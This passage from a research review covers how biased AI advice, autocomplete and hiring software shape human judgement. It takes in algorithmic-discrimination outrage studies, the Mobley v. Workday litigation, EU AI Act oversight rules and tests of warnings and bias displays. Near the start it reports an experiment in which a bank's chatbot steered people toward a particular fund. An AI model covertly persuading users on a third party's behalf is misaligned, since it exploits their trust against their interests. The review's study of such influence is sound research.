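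It does not rule the idea out. Some participants may have accepted that the bank had a motive and still thought of the chatbot as separate from the bank and neutral. Others may have read the disclosure and forgotten it once the chatbot began trying to persuade them. The researchers would need to know how neutral each participant thought the chatbot was to distinguish these two groups from people who did not care about impartiality.

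In another part of the experiment, human advisers earned money for steering people toward a particular fund. They succeeded, but significantly less than the chatbot did. The advisers weren't professionals, and a chatbot can produce a fluent argument for almost any fund within seconds. The chatbot may have been more persuasive because it argued better, rather than because of anything people believe about machines.

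Knowing that advice comes from an AI does not seem to make people more careful about its morality either. BlueSky Thinking's *AI Bringing Out the Worst in Humans Since 2022* describes an experiment led by Bernd Irlenbusch of the University of Cologne. Participants rolled a die and could earn more by lying about the result. Advice to lie made them cheat more whether it came from a person or an AI, and telling them it came from an AI did not change this. Advice to be honest had little effect from either source. People seem to have followed advice when it gave them an excuse to earn more.

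The same may apply to bias. A manager who already has doubts about hiring a woman may welcome a low score for her and question a high one. The software's advice would then reinforce the manager's prejudice more easily than correct it, even if the manager had no particular trust in software.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments on flattering chatbots. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce its effect on how they judged a quarrel. Across these experiments, an AI label alone made advice little or no more influential, and sometimes less. Much of the advice's influence appears to come from its content and from people's uncertainty about the answer.

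None of these studies tests whether people respond differently to the same racially biased shortlist when told that software, rather than a colleague, drew it up. The main worry about a human adviser is a hidden commission in investing, but in hiring it may be prejudice, and prejudice is where people seem most likely to expect a machine to do better. The belief that machines are impartial could therefore matter more in hiring than in choosing index funds.

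### Suggestions that change what people write

A cultural skew can influence people who are not asking for advice. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own countries since birth wrote four short texts in English. They described their favourite food, a celebrity they liked and a festival they celebrated, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off.

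36 of the Indian participants and 29 of the American participants were randomly assigned to receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. When they paused for a tenth of a second, up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor. They could press tab to accept the words or keep typing to ignore them. The other participants wrote without AI.

The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, but its most common suggestions involved pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. In a preliminary check, instructing the model to give American suggestions made no apparent difference, because it was already doing so. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer mentioned something Indian. The newer models that Daryani and colleagues tested in 2026 have a similar weakness, since they describe a country's values much better when the question names that country.

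| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Suggestions accepted per text | 25% | 19% |
| Average time without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Indian participants relied on the AI's suggestions more than American participants did, although the suggestions suited them less. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI led Indians to write more like Americans, in both style and subject matter. Some Indians described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. A sentence that explains Diwali to a foreigner, for example, may be accurate but still not reflect the writer's own point of view.

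Agarwal and colleagues also report that the Americans gained more efficiency from each accepted AI suggestion than the Indians did. The total time saved did not differ significantly in statistical terms, at 35% for the Indians and 30% for the Americans, but the Indians needed more suggestions to save that time.

One explanation is that the Indians had to spend time correcting Western suggestions. They edited at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but their test isn't sound because it treats 100 overlapping samples from the same texts as independent measurements. Drawing enough of these samples can make almost any gap look significant. With 144 Indian and 116 American texts, chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points.

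The difference in reliance is better supported, though the researchers counted each person's four texts as if four people had written them, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. The difference may also arise because many of the Indian participants were writing in a second language. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people doing so find such suggestions more attractive. Many of them may have accepted "is pizza because" to save effort in English, then written about pizza.

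Participants in this experiment didn't have to believe that the AI was impartial, or even think about whether it was. They ignored most suggestions, and they dismissed more than two-thirds of the ones they ignored within half a second, probably without reading them. They were also more likely to accept suggestions toward the end of a text, when the model had more text to work from and they had fewer words left to write. Bias can enter people's writing through small suggestions that they accept for convenience, without feeling that they are taking advice.

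### After the advice stops

Recruiters who have used biased software may retain its bias after their firm switches it off. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute report three experiments in which people carried out a simulated medical diagnosis, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had its help made the same errors, and continued to make them when they later diagnosed cases without it.

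Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that people and machines can pass a bias to each other. Their *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked happier or sadder on average, and leaned slightly toward "sad". An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this bias. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers then became more inclined to say "sad", often without realising how much it had influenced them.

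The effect was weaker when people learned from other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the algorithm's exaggeration and partly to how people see AI. This is some of the better evidence that people's beliefs about machines make a biased machine more influential, although the investment experiments suggest the opposite. But people may have thought the algorithm was better at averaging faces, not that it was fairer, since judging twelve faces at a glance is closer to measurement than choosing an employee is.

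AI may influence opinions in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views toward the model's. The experiment with Indian writers tested only whether their texts changed, not their tastes or views. If habits picked up from AI last, comparing a recruiter's decisions before and after switching off the software would underestimate its influence, because the recruiter's unaided choices would still contain some of the AI's bias.

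### Stated trust and actual reliance

Whether someone prefers a human or an AI adviser predicts very little about their use of AI advice, unless the preference is strong. Musso and Kappes found that people's intention to take advice from a source was a better predictor. A preference compares two advisers, but people usually have no alternative to compare when they decide. An investor who would have preferred a human adviser still has to decide what to do with the AI's recommendation.

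General trust in AI is also a poor predictor of who accepts its advice. In the experiment that measured it, people with little trust were as receptive as everyone else. People can dislike AI because of its effect on jobs or the companies that make it, but neither is a reason to reject a particular suggestion about how much to invest. Kappes sees a similar pattern among young people in Britain and the United States, who use AI more than older people do but view it more negatively.

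People's judgements of the advice itself are a better guide to whether they will be swayed by it. In the hiring experiment, people who thought the recommendations were good followed them more closely. But many who called them poor or unimportant were still strongly influenced, so these ratings would be a bad way to pick reviewers who can resist a biased system.

Managers who hear that their recruiters are sceptical of AI should therefore not assume that the recruiters are checking the software's work closely.

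## How people assign blame when a machine discriminates

People tend to be angrier about a biased selection process if a person did the discriminating than if software did. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues call this gap the algorithmic outrage deficit. In 2022 they published eight studies of it, mostly about women applying for technology jobs, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*.

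### The same discrimination by a person and by software

For the first study, Bigman and colleagues recruited 240 Americans online and analysed 230 responses. Participants read about AeonTech, a fictional company that received many applications from women for software engineering jobs but hired almost none. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of selection, where each applicant got between one and five stars. Some participants read that an HR specialist gave the stars, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did. In both versions, women systematically got fewer stars than men.

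Participants then rated the specialist or the algorithm from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the gap in standard deviations.

| Rating | Algorithm | HR specialist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80.17 | 89.09 | 0.41 |
| Is objective | 51.04 | 25.45 | 1.04 |
| Has a prejudiced motive | 54.04 | 72.43 | 0.69 |

Most participants accepted that the algorithm had discriminated, yet they gave it twice the objectivity score of the specialist who had done the same thing. The algorithm's score was still only 51, the middle of the scale, so they did not think it was very objective. Participants rated whether the decision-maker was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions, all of which can be true of biased software.

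The second study added questions about anger, outrage and disgust. Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 73 when the specialist had. The difference was not significant among the first 240 people, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more before doing so.

Five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination found gaps of between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. The 0.80 gap came from the smallest sample, 122 people, and the 0.26 gap from the largest, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. Small samples produce more erratic results, so the British figure is probably the best guide, and the effect appears modest.

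### Less mind, less motive, less outrage

According to Bigman and colleagues, people think software has less of a mind than a person does, especially when it comes to feelings. They are therefore less likely to think prejudice motivated its decision, so the decision outrages them less. In the second study, differences in perceived motive statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. But people who are already angry may also attribute worse motives, so this analysis cannot establish whether the perceived motive or the outrage came first.

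To test the explanation more directly, the researchers tried to change the perceived motive without changing what the software did. They told 783 North Americans about discrimination by either a human recruiter or a program. Some were also told that the company that made the program was hostile to women and paid them less, and some that women ran the company and it paid everyone equally. Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

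| Who discriminated | Prejudiced motive | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Software from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Software, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Software from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Software from the sexist company caused as much outrage as the human recruiter. This supports the explanation that outrage depends on perceived motive, but motive cannot be the only influence. Perceived motive was 0.90 points lower for software whose makers were not described than for the human, but outrage was only 0.33 points lower. For the egalitarian company's software, motive was only another 0.41 points lower, while outrage was another 0.56 points lower. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been reacting to whether they liked or disliked the company.

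Another experiment, with 737 participants, avoided that problem by describing the same algorithm either as a calculating tool or as something with human-like tastes and opinions. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, as expected, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving of software that seems human, which cancelled the effect. That is plausible, but the predicted change in outrage did not occur.

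### Excusing a machine without trusting it

People might be less angry at software than at a person for discriminating against women applicants because software has no ill will towards women, or because they think it was probably right about the applicants. Only the second reason involves trusting the software's judgement. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding that algorithmic decisions can strengthen stereotypes concerns the second reason, but the first alone is enough to explain this outrage deficit.

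An AeonTech study with 458 Americans helps separate the two. Participants rated their outrage at the company after reading how it screened applicants, and again after learning that the screening discriminated against women.

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm | HR specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.58 | 11.42 |
| After learning of it | 64.50 | 60.15 |

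Outrage rose by about 41 points when an algorithm had discriminated and by 49 when a person had. However, outrage at the company that used the algorithm started higher, and the final levels did not differ significantly. People had disliked the use of software from the start, and they thought it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen résumés than for a specialist to do so.

Participants also did not think the algorithm had judged the women correctly. They rated the hiring process as very unfair in both versions, at 18 out of 100 for the algorithm and 20 for the specialist. Few agreed that men are statistically better at maths, and they were no more likely to agree in the algorithm version. They attributed less prejudice to the software than to the specialist, even though they did not want it to do the job and did not accept its results.

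The study also gives reason to doubt that a company gains much by blaming its software. In another experiment, where each participant compared two discriminating companies, the one using an algorithm was rated slightly less negatively than the one with a human recruiter (54 against 60). It also got less credit when its hiring favoured equality (42 against 51). Seeing the companies side by side may have drawn attention to the difference.

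The outrage deficit persisted among people who knew about AI. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, whose outrage averaged 6.16 out of 7 when an algorithm discriminated and 6.60 when a person did. The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. But respondents called about equally strongly for a public apology, an internal audit and efforts to hire more women in both cases, though the sample was small enough that the survey could have missed a moderate difference in these demands.

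Later evidence on how people judge biased software is mixed. In the 2023 loan experiment by Mok and colleagues, people judged the model more harshly than the analyst. However, the experiment measured perceived fairness rather than outrage, so it does not directly contradict the AeonTech results. People may think software evaluates applicants poorly without thinking it malicious.

Victims of discrimination may also react differently from bystanders. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women narrowly missed statistical significance. All eight studies predate ChatGPT, and people who talk to chatbots every day may attribute more of a mind to software than those participants did.

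### What the absence of malice excuses

People may be partly justified in feeling less anger at a machine that discriminates than at a person who does. If blame is a response to ill will, software, which has none, deserves less blame than a recruiter who dislikes women. Bigman and colleagues do not call this difference in anger irrational, and they note that an algorithm's bias can be easier to correct than a person's.

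Discrimination can be wrong without malice. Reinhardt's *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* draws on the philosopher Deborah Hellman's view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not they feel demeaned. On that view, a system that consistently treats women as lesser engineers could wrong them even if nobody wished them harm.

The software's lack of malice also has little bearing on the conduct of the people who deployed it. An employer chooses to buy the product, decides whether to compare its results for different groups, and can stop using it. People blame others for carelessness as well as for cruelty. They would blame a restaurant, for example, if its customers became ill because nobody had checked the refrigerator.

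How much an employer deserves blame depends on what it could reasonably have discovered. A small firm may be unable to inspect a vendor's secret scoring rules or test them on enough applicants, which is a reason to hold the vendor responsible too. The programmers' good reputation reduced outrage in the experiment, but it is a weaker excuse because women lost the same jobs whether the programmers were egalitarian or sexist.

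### Liability without intent

The last of the eight studies concerned legal liability. The researchers told 225 men, all from the United States or Canada, that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII, the main American law against discrimination at work. Participants' support for holding the company liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had discriminated and 67 when a person had.

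Those answers are partly a sensible application of the instructions, which told participants that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. Title VII also allows claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that look neutral but disproportionately disadvantage one group. Applicants do not have to prove intent, though an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The study did not cover this kind of claim, which suits biased software much better than a claim of intentional prejudice.

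The leading American case on AI hiring tools began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not pointed to facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Even if Workday had known about a discriminatory effect, that would not have been enough to show intent. She allowed his disparate-impact claims to go ahead, so the software's lack of a motive mattered only to the claims of intentional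 discrimination.

Workday argued that these laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Lin disagreed, because the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Workday's customers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. At the hearing, she had given the example of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her warning that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

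In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join the case in a nationwide action over age discrimination. Chang (2026) writes in *Algorithm as Agent* that it could be the largest action of its kind ever, because Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. New plaintiffs have since added claims of sex discrimination.

In June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability and illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The alleged practice is much like that of the recruiter's software, which awards a point for unbroken employment. Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false, and says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected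 traits". Even if that is true, it does not answer the complaint, because a job qualification can act as a proxy for a protected trait.

In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal on the age claim, and Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence. Her rulings so far concern which claims may proceed, not whether the software discriminates. The age claim is also legally uncertain because, as HR Dive notes, two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact.

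The federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. According to Chang, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its AI hiring guidance from its website in January 2025, and an executive order in April directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Neither step changed the text of Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But enforcement now depends more on applicants who know that software screened them and are angry enough to bring a case. If algorithmic discrimination causes less outrage, fewer people may sue, though none of the eight studies measured whether participants would take legal action.

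### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies before anyone has suffered harm. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those used to analyse CVs, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to disregard or override the system's output.

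These duties do not yet apply to hiring software. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for this category of system as 2 December 2027.

Article 14's reliance on human overseers could affect whom the public blames, although the article does not specify who should compensate a rejected applicant. Once a recruiter has approved a biased shortlist, people can attribute prejudice to the recruiter, even if the recruiter only copied the software's recommendations and someone else chose the software.

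## What helps people notice skew and adjust

Under the EU AI Act, human overseers are supposed to override a biased system, but they can do so only if they notice the bias. In experiments, most people miss bias in a system's training data, and many miss it in the system's results. Researchers have tested remedies such as labels on the data, coaching and warnings. A good remedy makes people less likely to follow bad advice without making them less likely to follow good advice, but few trials have measured both effects.

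### Why skewed data is hard to see

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 769 participants saw photographs supposedly used to train an AI system to recognise emotions. In the first, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only White faces, both happy and sad. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and White participants and added the opposite sets (happy Black and sad White faces, or only Black faces) and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

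In all three experiments, most participants reported no bias when the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than White participants to identify bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

This kind of correlation is hard to see because each picture is labelled correctly. Suppose a set contains 50 happy White faces and 50 sad Black faces. Half the faces are Black and half are happy, so a viewer can find the fault only by comparing race across the "happy" and "sad" headings, which draw attention to emotion instead. The viewer must also realise that software could sort all 100 faces correctly by skin colour alone, without learning what a smile looks like.

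Mistakes in a system's output are much easier to spot than skew in its training data, since anyone can see that "sad" is the wrong label for a smiling man. When participants saw a system that labels facial emotions misread Black faces and read White ones correctly, they judged it by those errors and paid little attention to the training data.

Some participants may have noticed the skew even though their answers didn't show it. A person could see that all the sad faces were Black, assume that the developers had accounted for it, and still say that the system treated everyone equally.

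People can also miss skewed results. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, showed 260 German speakers a hiring algorithm's scores for applicants to two jobs. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10 points out of 100 below equally qualified Germans and never put them in its final selection. Only 41% of these participants said that it favoured Germans. Among those who saw unbiased scores, 12% said the same, which suggests that some people were guessing.

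Participants could change the scores, and on average they partly corrected the bias. Compared with people who saw unbiased scores, they made edits that closed roughly two to seven points of the ten-point gap, depending on the job and the pair of applicants. Those who edited more were no more likely to report bias, perhaps because they fixed individual scores that looked wrong without noticing a pattern. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to report the bias, so an employer can't assume that all reviewers are equally likely to report it.

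### What labels on the data tell people

Developers could describe a system's training data on screen and let users judge it. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) tested this with 430 people and another supposed emotion-reading system. Some participants saw sample photographs with all the labels correct, while others saw samples with half the labels wrong. The researchers then showed some participants how the system classified two White and two Black faces. It got either all four right or only the White faces.

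Correct labels made the data seem about three points more credible on a seven-point scale. The table shows how trust in the system's competence, also rated out of seven, varied with the data's credibility.

| What participants saw the system do | Trust if the data seemed less credible | Trust if the data seemed more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 5.62 |
| Classify all four faces correctly | 4.61 | 5.75 |
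| Misread both Black faces | 3.53 | 3.66 |

Credible data barely increased this kind of trust once participants had seen the system fail on Black faces, but it still made them feel warmer toward the system and more willing to take its advice. Chen and Sundar estimate that correct labels, by making the data more credible, raised that willingness by 1.4 to 1.8 points among people who had seen the biased errors and by 2.3 to 3.0 points among people who had seen no results.

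Participants may have dismissed two errors as isolated. When the system misread every Black face they saw, they still rated it only 4.07 out of 7 for racial bias, where 4 is neutral. Correct labels are poor evidence of fairness, because every label is correct even in the set where the White faces are happy and the Black faces are sad.

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment in which some of the 597 participants saw cues that the training data, or the people who labelled it, were racially diverse. Either cue raised their expectations of fairness, and higher expectations went with higher trust. In *Could this be Racially Biased?*, an earlier summary of the design, Chen and Sundar explain that they also varied whether the system's results were biased and whether it asked users for feedback.

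Such a cue informs people only if it helps them tell fair systems from unfair ones. A racial breakdown would reveal that a training set has only White faces, which is a real cause of errors. It would not reveal that all the happy faces are White and all the sad faces are Black, because a developer could truthfully advertise that set as half Black and half White. The labellers' backgrounds reveal even less, since a diverse group could label every face correctly without changing the correlation between race and emotion. Without more detail, these cues mostly reassure people. To inform them, a developer would have to state the problem explicitly, for example by saying that all the sad faces are Black.

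Asking for feedback can also change trust without changing the system. In the 2024 experiment, it gave people a greater sense of control, which was associated with more willingness to rely on the system. It also made the unbiased system harder for White participants to use. By contrast, Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system's outlines of objects in photographs trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Correcting the system had no such effect when the task was to choose the most relevant words in a text, which is more a matter of opinion.

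### Showing results by group

People judge bias by a system's mistakes, so developers could show them the mistakes before they start using it. A few examples are not enough, because a small sample can hide bias or suggest bias that isn't there. In a demonstration with two White faces and two Black faces, a system that is right for 90% of White faces and 80% of Black faces would classify all four correctly about half the time (0.9² × 0.8² ≈ 0.52). A fair system that is right for 80% of each group would misread both faces of one race and neither of the other about 5% of the time.

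Summarising many results avoids this problem. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) used a large number of portraits that Stable Diffusion XL, an older image generator, produced from 40 prompts such as "a doctor" or "a felon". It aligned the faces and took the median of each pixel to make one composite portrait per prompt. Software classified only six of the 40 composites as women. The composites for criminal and marginalised groups had darker skin than those for white-collar workers.

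In a test with 291 Americans, people recognised these patterns equally well from the composites and from a table of figures, but spent less time on the composites (an average of 56 seconds, compared with 83). Both formats moderately lowered people's trust in AI outputs and their belief that AI treats groups equally. Participants saw results from only one model, though, so they may also have become more suspicious of systems with different faults or none. A composite can also hide variation. If most but not all of the generated doctors are men, the composite may look like a man.

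Accuracy figures can make people rely less on a system. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, a 2022 face-matching study, reviewers saw an algorithm's answer before judging whether two photographs showed the same person. With no accuracy figure, the answer shifted their threshold for declaring a match by 0.45 standard units. In a second experiment, the shift was 0.25 when reviewers read that the algorithm was 95% accurate and 0.16 when they read that it was 65% accurate. Each figure covered all faces combined, so reviewers could not tell from it whether to trust the algorithm less for some faces than for others.

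Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a display that broke the results down by group. They asked 48 Americans, half Black and half White, to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers compared how accurately each participant judged Black and White candidates.

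The average gap in accuracy between the races fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 11 with the chart. But participants made only 8 decisions without AI, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. The last column shows the average gap to expect from someone who is right 60% of the time for both races, about the participants' overall accuracy.

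| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Luck could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent improvement. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run before the study that the unequal numbers would not matter, but given these figures, they seem to have mattered. Participants also agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%), and their overall accuracy did not change.

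Participants rated the tool less easy to use with the chart, at 65 out of 100 rather than 73. The chart also could not have helped them much, because the researchers generated the bias figures at random and balanced the recommendations across groups, so a large figure did not mean worse advice. A better trial would use advice with a real racial skew and give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

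### Coaching people as they write prompts

Some of the bias in generated text and images depends on what the user asks for. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an image generator that comments on a prompt before producing an image. When someone asks for beautiful girls in a forest, for example, it warns that the prompt may define women by their looks and suggests "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

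The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to this coaching, to coaching on writing more detailed prompts, or to no coaching. Those coached on inclusiveness reported more awareness of bias than people with no coaching, and more confidence in their prompts than either other group. They also thought they were better at matching their trust to the system's reliability, but the university's account doesn't include a test of whether they were.

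Both kinds of coaching frustrated people. Some resented the criticism, and others complained that the generator still produced biased images after warning them about bias. The tool even flagged a request for "a cute toad". The researchers suggest tailoring its advice more closely to the prompt and letting users switch it off.

More neutral wording, such as "individuals" instead of "girls", can avoid one stereotype but also leave more of the picture to the model. Most of the composites from Stable Diffusion XL showed men, although the prompts did not specify men. Users who want a varied group may get better results by describing one.

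People who know a result is skewed do not always reject it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more socially privileged when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers trained AI scoring models to reduce the distortions, writers accepted the resulting text less often. People may put up with a skew they dislike if the same text makes them sound competent.

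### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

People see their own prejudices more easily when they think the decisions are somebody else's. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) tested whether an algorithm could help people see their own biases. Their nine experiments had more than 6,000 participants in total, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*

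In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb homes. Each listing gave a star rating and a host's name that suggested the host was Black or White. The researchers then explained how a host's race might influence ratings, showed participants a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was that bias had affected them. Some participants saw their own ratings, labeled as their own. Others saw their own ratings but believed that an algorithm or another person had produced them. Still others saw ratings from a real algorithm trained on their choices.

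Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in their own, even when the ratings were identical. The same was true in other experiments on age, sex and attractiveness. People who judge their own choices tend to search their memory for a prejudiced thought and usually don't find one, but they can judge somebody else's choices only by the results. The effect was strongest among participants who generally see more bias in others than in themselves.

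In the final experiment, people could correct the ratings. They were more likely to correct them when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased. This is stronger evidence than a rise in awareness because people's decisions improved.

However, participants saw about as much bias in another person's ratings as in an algorithm's, so the benefit comes from judging someone else's work rather than from suspicion of machines. The researchers also told participants which kind of bias to look for, which helps explain why they noticed it when most people who looked at the emotion data did not.

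An employer could use this method without deceiving anyone by training a simple model on a recruiter's past ratings and showing the recruiter how it scores men and women. It is less certain whether recruiters would then change their own habits. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge notes that people find bias in an algorithm less threatening and tend to blame the algorithm, even when it has learned from their own choices.

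### More distrust or better judgement

A warning can make people reject bad advice simply by making them reject more advice of every kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures that separate this from an improvement in judgement:

- relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right;
- relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

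A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both measures. In an invented example, a recruiter and an AI system disagree about 70 applicants, and the AI is right about 50 of them.

| | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Correct decisions out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 40 + 8 = 48 |
| Warning that lowers all trust | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30 + 12 = 42 |
| Warning that improves judgement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40 + 12 = 52 |

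If a trial measured only how often people resisted bad advice, the two warnings would score the same, even though one leads to more mistakes than no warning. An employer might still accept some extra mistakes if the bad advice mainly affects one group, but it should make that trade-off knowingly.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings about AI error when the AI's advice was systematically wrong. In their first experiment, 175 students sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. An AI system gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 samples but wrong advice on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The students later sorted more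 samples without the AI.

| What students read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample without the AI | Errors on equally difficult samples where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% | 5% |

The two statements describe the same accuracy, but only the one about errors led to significantly fewer mistakes than no information, and only in the second half of the session with the AI. Once the AI was removed, the differences were not statistically significant. Students given no information estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they followed its bad advice most often. Knowing roughly how often the system was wrong evidently did not help them recognize when to disregard it.

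The warning seems to have improved students' judgement, because it reduced errors where the advice was bad and barely changed them where it was good. But the task could not clearly distinguish better judgement from general distrust. Students could sort the samples well by eye, so someone who distrusted all of the advice would have done almost as well. Distrusting all advice would do more harm to the decisions of a recruiter who lacks a reliable opinion of an applicant.

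In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also helped. The third experiment, with 243 people, compared warned and unwarned users with people who had no AI support. The warning again helped somewhat, but people who used the AI still made more errors than those who worked alone. For a task that people already do well, removing a biased assistant may be safer than warning them about it.

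Experience may not protect people either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI recommendations made people more inclined to give a positive answer, even when their overall performance stayed the same. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but the recommendations shifted their threshold for a positive answer just as much. A firm that checks only its reviewers' accuracy would miss this shift.

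Explanations can also fail because they often give reasons to follow the advice. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, published in 2025, participants chose personality traits for men and women after a simulated AI had made suggestions. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotypical, and suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes made them less so. In a further experiment, ChatGPT wrote short character descriptions to explain the suggestions. The suggestions influenced choices about as much as before, so the explanations did not help people resist them. A helpful explanation would probably have to reveal something that counts against the advice, such as that the system lowered a score because of a career break.

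### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer can also form an opinion before looking at the AI's, since the order in which people see things seems to matter. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that shoppers agreed more with AI summaries of product reviews when the summaries came first, and were more sceptical when they could compare them with the reviews. A recruiter who reads the CV before the AI's score may likewise be harder to sway, though product reviews are very different from hiring.

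People who commit to an answer first can still be swayed by advice. In investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, participants chose an amount first and still moved toward the advice. Evidence from real hiring is weak but more encouraging. The recruiters Kaya and Bogers studied chose women and men most equally when they also searched the database themselves.

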